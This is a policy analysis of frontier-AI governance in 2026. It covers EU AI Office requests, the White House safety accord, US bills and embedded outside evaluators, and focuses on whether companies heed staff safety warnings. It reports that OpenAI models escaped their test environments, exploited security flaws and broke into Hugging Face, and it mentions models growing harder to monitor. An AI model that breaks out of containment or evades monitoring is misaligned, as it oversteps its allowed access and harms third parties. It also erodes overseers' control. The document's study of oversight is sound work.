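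The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Those questions may have covered responsibility for risk or even culture, but the full list is not public.

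The office also opened a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites them to report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These companies may notice missing documentation or an unsafe model, but they will rarely know whether the developer's staff are afraid to raise concerns.

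The Commission then demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes her remarks from Euronews. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

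In November the Commission asked further questions, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

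None of the publicly described questions is directly about governance or culture. The question about changed practices comes closest, because a company might answer that a different executive now approves risky tests, but it could also just list new firewalls. The American attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August were more direct, telling it to preserve employees' concerns and complaints about safeguards.

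The AI Office's priorities are defensible. After a model has attacked other companies, the most urgent question is whether it could happen again, and better security reduces that risk sooner than better management does. But the Office could easily have added a question about who objected beforehand. Without that information, officials can't tell whether a company failed to foresee a danger or foresaw it and went ahead.

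In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc writes that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January.

### Can the EU enforce culture indirectly?

The argument that the EU can reach safety culture rests on the breadth of Article 55. A company cannot properly assess systemic risks, as the article requires, if it does not hear from its own testers. A company that has signed the Code has also accepted that a healthy risk culture is part of managing those risks, so it would struggle to argue that culture is irrelevant. The Commission can demand the evidence, punish misleading answers, treat ignored warnings as negligence and turn a company's offers into binding commitments. Indirect enforcement of this kind is normal, as when American prosecutors convicted Al Capone of tax evasion.

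 The lesser charge was the one they could prove.

The case against reading Article 55 of the Act as covering culture starts with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have an accountability framework for management and staff. Article 55 contains nothing similar, which suggests that legislators knew how to regulate management and chose not to do so there. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 17, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

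Sceptics can also point to the design of the powers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the Act as "artifact-centric" because it regulates separate models and systems and may miss risks that arise when AI agents act in the real world. The paper also argues that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents. Both criticisms apply to culture too, because a culture of silence shows up only in how people behave over months, which an official who spends a week testing a model would not see.

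Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several politicians and researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, which are easier to verify than claims about culture.

The sceptics are right that the AI Office would struggle to compel a company to improve its culture before anything has gone wrong, although it can ask about the culture and try to persuade the company to change. After a serious incident, the argument for indirect enforcement is much stronger, provided that someone had put a warning in writing beforehand.

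Without any new law, the AI Office could use its next round of requests to ask each provider for every written objection to a launch in the past year, along with what the company decided and who decided it. A company with no objections to report would have to explain why, and one that left some out would risk a fine.

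## Autumn 2026: ignored warnings, new pledges and outside observers

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

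The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the report, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

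### How strong the evidence is

The journalists saw the emails, so the employees almost certainly gave the warning. But the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' account. We also don't know whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. Staff at a large company raise many concerns, so after an accident someone can usually find one that came true.

OpenAI's own investigation of the breach, published as a technical report in August, weakens this defence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The problem the two employees worried about was therefore real and visible before the breach.

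OpenAI also at first dismissed independent researchers who had found flaws that let them read staff messages, internal code and users' chats, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed model escapes similar to OpenAI's.

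OpenAI has since paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". These decisions show some commitment from its leaders, but they came after a public scandal, whereas the two employees had asked for more care when the company was under no outside scrutiny.

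Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that after the incident, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action in San Francisco. They allege that the breach violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, and they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't use the models' autonomous actions as a defense.

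### What the existing provisions required

By 2026 OpenAI had made several promises about its internal governance. The table shows what a company that received a warning like this one was supposed to do under each instrument, and whether anyone is known to have used that instrument against OpenAI over the incident.

| Instrument | What it asked of the company | Known use over the incident |
|---|---|---|
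| NIST's playbook | Let experts challenge a decision, with the authority to change it (voluntary) | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Have a process for reporting concerns, if the company seeks a certificate | None |
| Seoul Commitment VI | Assign roles and "sufficient resources", with nothing on warnings | None |
| EU Code, Measure 8.3 | Ensure a "reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk | None, though the Commission has questioned OpenAI about the incident |
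| California's SB 53 | Follow its own framework and not punish covered employees for protected reports | The class action, on the separate issue of autonomy |
| Consumer protection and computer crime laws | Nothing specific to warnings | Fifteen attorneys general, the FTC and the class action |

Measure 8.3 fits the facts best. Executives who answer a concern about monitoring by citing the release date will struggle to show that they weighed the risk. But the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the breach, and it cannot fine a company for breaking Measure 8.3 alone.

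SB 53 does not require a company to act on a warning, and it requires the company to send updates and inform directors only about reports made through the anonymous channel. The two employees emailed executives directly. If SB 53 was already in force, the same message sent through the anonymous channel should have reached OpenAI's directors within three months, whereas an email to an executive could stop with that executive. The law may therefore do less for staff who trust their managers enough to write to them openly.

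OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy might not have helped either, because its review of safety concerns mainly checks how the company reached a decision, and here the executives had the emails and the authority to decide.

The people who have acted against OpenAI mostly used laws that predate frontier AI. These laws do not require anyone to listen to staff, but an ignored warning can be important evidence in a case brought under them. Marcus predicts that the Times headline will be "Exhibit One" if somebody sues OpenAI over harm its models caused, and he compares it to the Ford Pinto scandal, which involved a car with a dangerous fuel tank. The fifteen attorneys general seem to have anticipated this. Eight weeks before the public learned that any such emails existed, they told OpenAI to preserve records of employees' concerns about testing safeguards.

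### The White House accord

On the day the Times published its report, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Brockman for OpenAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

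The accord describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. "robust internal controls", including controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models
2. internal oversight staff with enough power to stop models from hacking into systems
3. an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work
4. a committee of the board that evaluates reports from internal and external auditors

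This is close to the three lines model behind Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, with an outside auditor added. Meta refused to sign the Code because it went too far beyond the AI Act, but its chief executive reportedly drafted a document that recommends a board committee and an outside audit. This suggests that Meta objected more to legal exposure than to the governance structure.

The second layer is the most relevant to the two employees, who could see a problem but could not make anyone fix it. If "empowered" staff could stop a test until somebody was monitoring it properly, the executives' reply would not have settled the matter. Under the Illinois law, an auditor examines the "empowerment" of senior personnel for the same reason. But the accord lets each company decide how much power its staff need.

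### "Believe" and "should"

Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, gives the closest reading of the text in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because they make a breach impossible to prove. The word "will" appears once, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

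Martin's former colleagues could accept an agreement only if it was effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. He thinks the accord contains promising ideas but leaves others to create those conditions. He also argues that a company will move money and computing power into safety only if the next dollar for safety is worth as much as the next dollar for capabilities. Coglianese and Lazer's model leads to the same conclusion for a pledge with no penalty.

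Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Courts enforce constitutions, but Duball notes that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy of 2023 is a precedent, as it helped to shape the state laws that now require frameworks. But the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so the accord may record existing practice more than it changes it.

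### How it compares with Seoul

All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul Commitment VI | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About twenty | Six |
| Strength of the promise | Companies pledge to do it | Companies "believe" that each "should" do it |
| Responsibility inside the company | Assigned roles and "sufficient resources" | Oversight staff with enough power |
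| Outside check | None (Commitment VIII asks companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved) | An independent auditor |
| Board | Not mentioned | A committee that evaluates the auditors' reports |
| Staff who object | Not mentioned | No known provision |

The accord is worded less firmly than the Seoul commitments, but its measures are more specific. It is unclear what "internal accountability and governance frameworks" have to contain, whereas anyone with access to a company's board papers can check whether a committee met and read an auditor's report. Combining the Seoul "will" with the White House list would have produced the strongest voluntary promise on governance so far. It would still have given employees like the two at OpenAI no way to reach the auditor or the committee without going through the executives they are worried about.

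### Deadlines for the accord

The government later tried to make the accord more concrete. In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, would lead it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. It told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

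On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

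The dates make a breach much easier to see. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but writes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

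Suppose Brackwater AI had signed the accord. On 30 December it could rename its existing test group the "model safety team" and hire an accounting firm to check who has passwords to its servers. In January it could adopt a two-page standard and have three independent directors spend twenty minutes on a slide presentation. Brackwater would then have met every deadline, but its head of research could still have rejected a tester's warning that same week, and neither the accountants nor the directors would have heard about it.

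The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. If Brackwater announced that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when the auditor had only looked at passwords, it could face action under consumer protection law or SB 53. Ferguson, a member of the task force that set the deadlines, also runs the FTC, which can punish false claims. However, Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

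### Other pledges, and the bills in Congress

The other pledges of late 2026 add little on internal governance. The most informative is the second round of reporting on the G7's Hiroshima code. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports from June to September 2026, compared with 25 in 2025. One of the seven reporting themes is organisational governance and incident management. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can see how many organisations have a practice and compare how each carries it out.

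Tick boxes improve on a purely narrative report because a company that leaves one empty has admitted to a gap. But reporting is voluntary, and each company fills in its own form. The OECD also redesigned the framework partly to attract smaller firms, so more reports would not necessarily provide more information about frontier AI. Even the company most likely to ignore a warning could truthfully tick a box for having a reporting channel.

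In Britain, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. Developers promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse mentions no commitment on boards, responsible officers or staff, and describes the principles' binding force as unclear.

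The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a broader agreement between countries. In a speech on 30 November, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could cover a developer's internal governance, as the audits in Illinois will, or only its models. Other governments have not yet agreed to any text, so Britain could still propose that developers disclose the warnings that came before an incident as well as the incident.

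American legislators have gone further on paper. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which is law:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
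- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for safety culture, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Liability for third-party harm would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and an executive who knows the company will have to pay for an escape has more reason to answer an email about monitoring. The kind of licence Schiff proposes depends mainly on tests of the model, so it would reveal a bad culture only if the regulator also asked how the company had handled objections. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so they would add to the governance duties in California, New York and Illinois.

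### Observers inside the companies

Two developers have already given outsiders access without a law requiring it. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks for a regulator. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

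OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

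These agreements address the biggest weakness of almost every culture provision since 2023, which is that the company holds nearly all the evidence. An observer who spends months in an office can notice things that an ISO auditor on a scheduled visit would miss, such as everyone in a meeting going silent when the head of research comes in. The European AI Office has set up a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

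METR has been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

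The two OpenAI employees had complained about the same problem, weak monitoring. At Anthropic, the public learned of it from outsiders with access to unpublished material, not from a leaked email. This is good evidence that outside reviewers can find gaps in safeguards. It does not show whether Anthropic's own staff had pointed out the same gap or, if they had, how their managers replied.

### Can the observers report on culture?

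Outside observers could examine safety culture, but their agreements are mainly about models. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight at all. An observer with an ordinary employee's access could not read emails between two colleagues and a senior executive, and so would not have seen the OpenAI warnings unless someone had mentioned them. At OpenAI, an assessor whose agreed scope is deception in models may have no reason to ask about staff concerns.

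Assessors also need to choose carefully which concerns to examine, because a small random sample can easily miss the serious ones. Suppose Brackwater's staff raise 200 safety concerns in a year, and executives dismiss two serious ones to meet a launch date. An assessor who reads ten concerns at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them. It would be better to read every concern raised about one model in the month before its release, follow each to the final decision, and ask the people who raised them whether the answer was honest.

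The assessor could then publish how many concerns staff raised, how many got a reply with reasons, how many changed the plan, and how many managers rejected because of the schedule. These numbers would not reveal trade secrets, so a company would have trouble justifying redacting them. They would also be much harder to skew in the company's favor than a staff survey, because they record what managers did. As far as is publicly known, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked its assessors for anything like this.

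The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. Examiners work for an authority with legal powers over the bank, so the bank cannot ask them to leave because it dislikes their findings. METR and the others are there because the companies agreed to it. An assessor that wants to stay may soften its criticism of executives who could end the arrangement, even if it would publish a harsh finding about a model.

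Staff may also be unsure what they can safely tell an outsider. A METR evaluator working inside the company is probably not one of the recipients SB 53 lists, so an engineer who told the evaluator about an ignored warning might have no protection under that law if the company fired her for it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and put government evaluators inside the company, she could argue that telling one of them counted as reporting to a federal authority, which is on the list.
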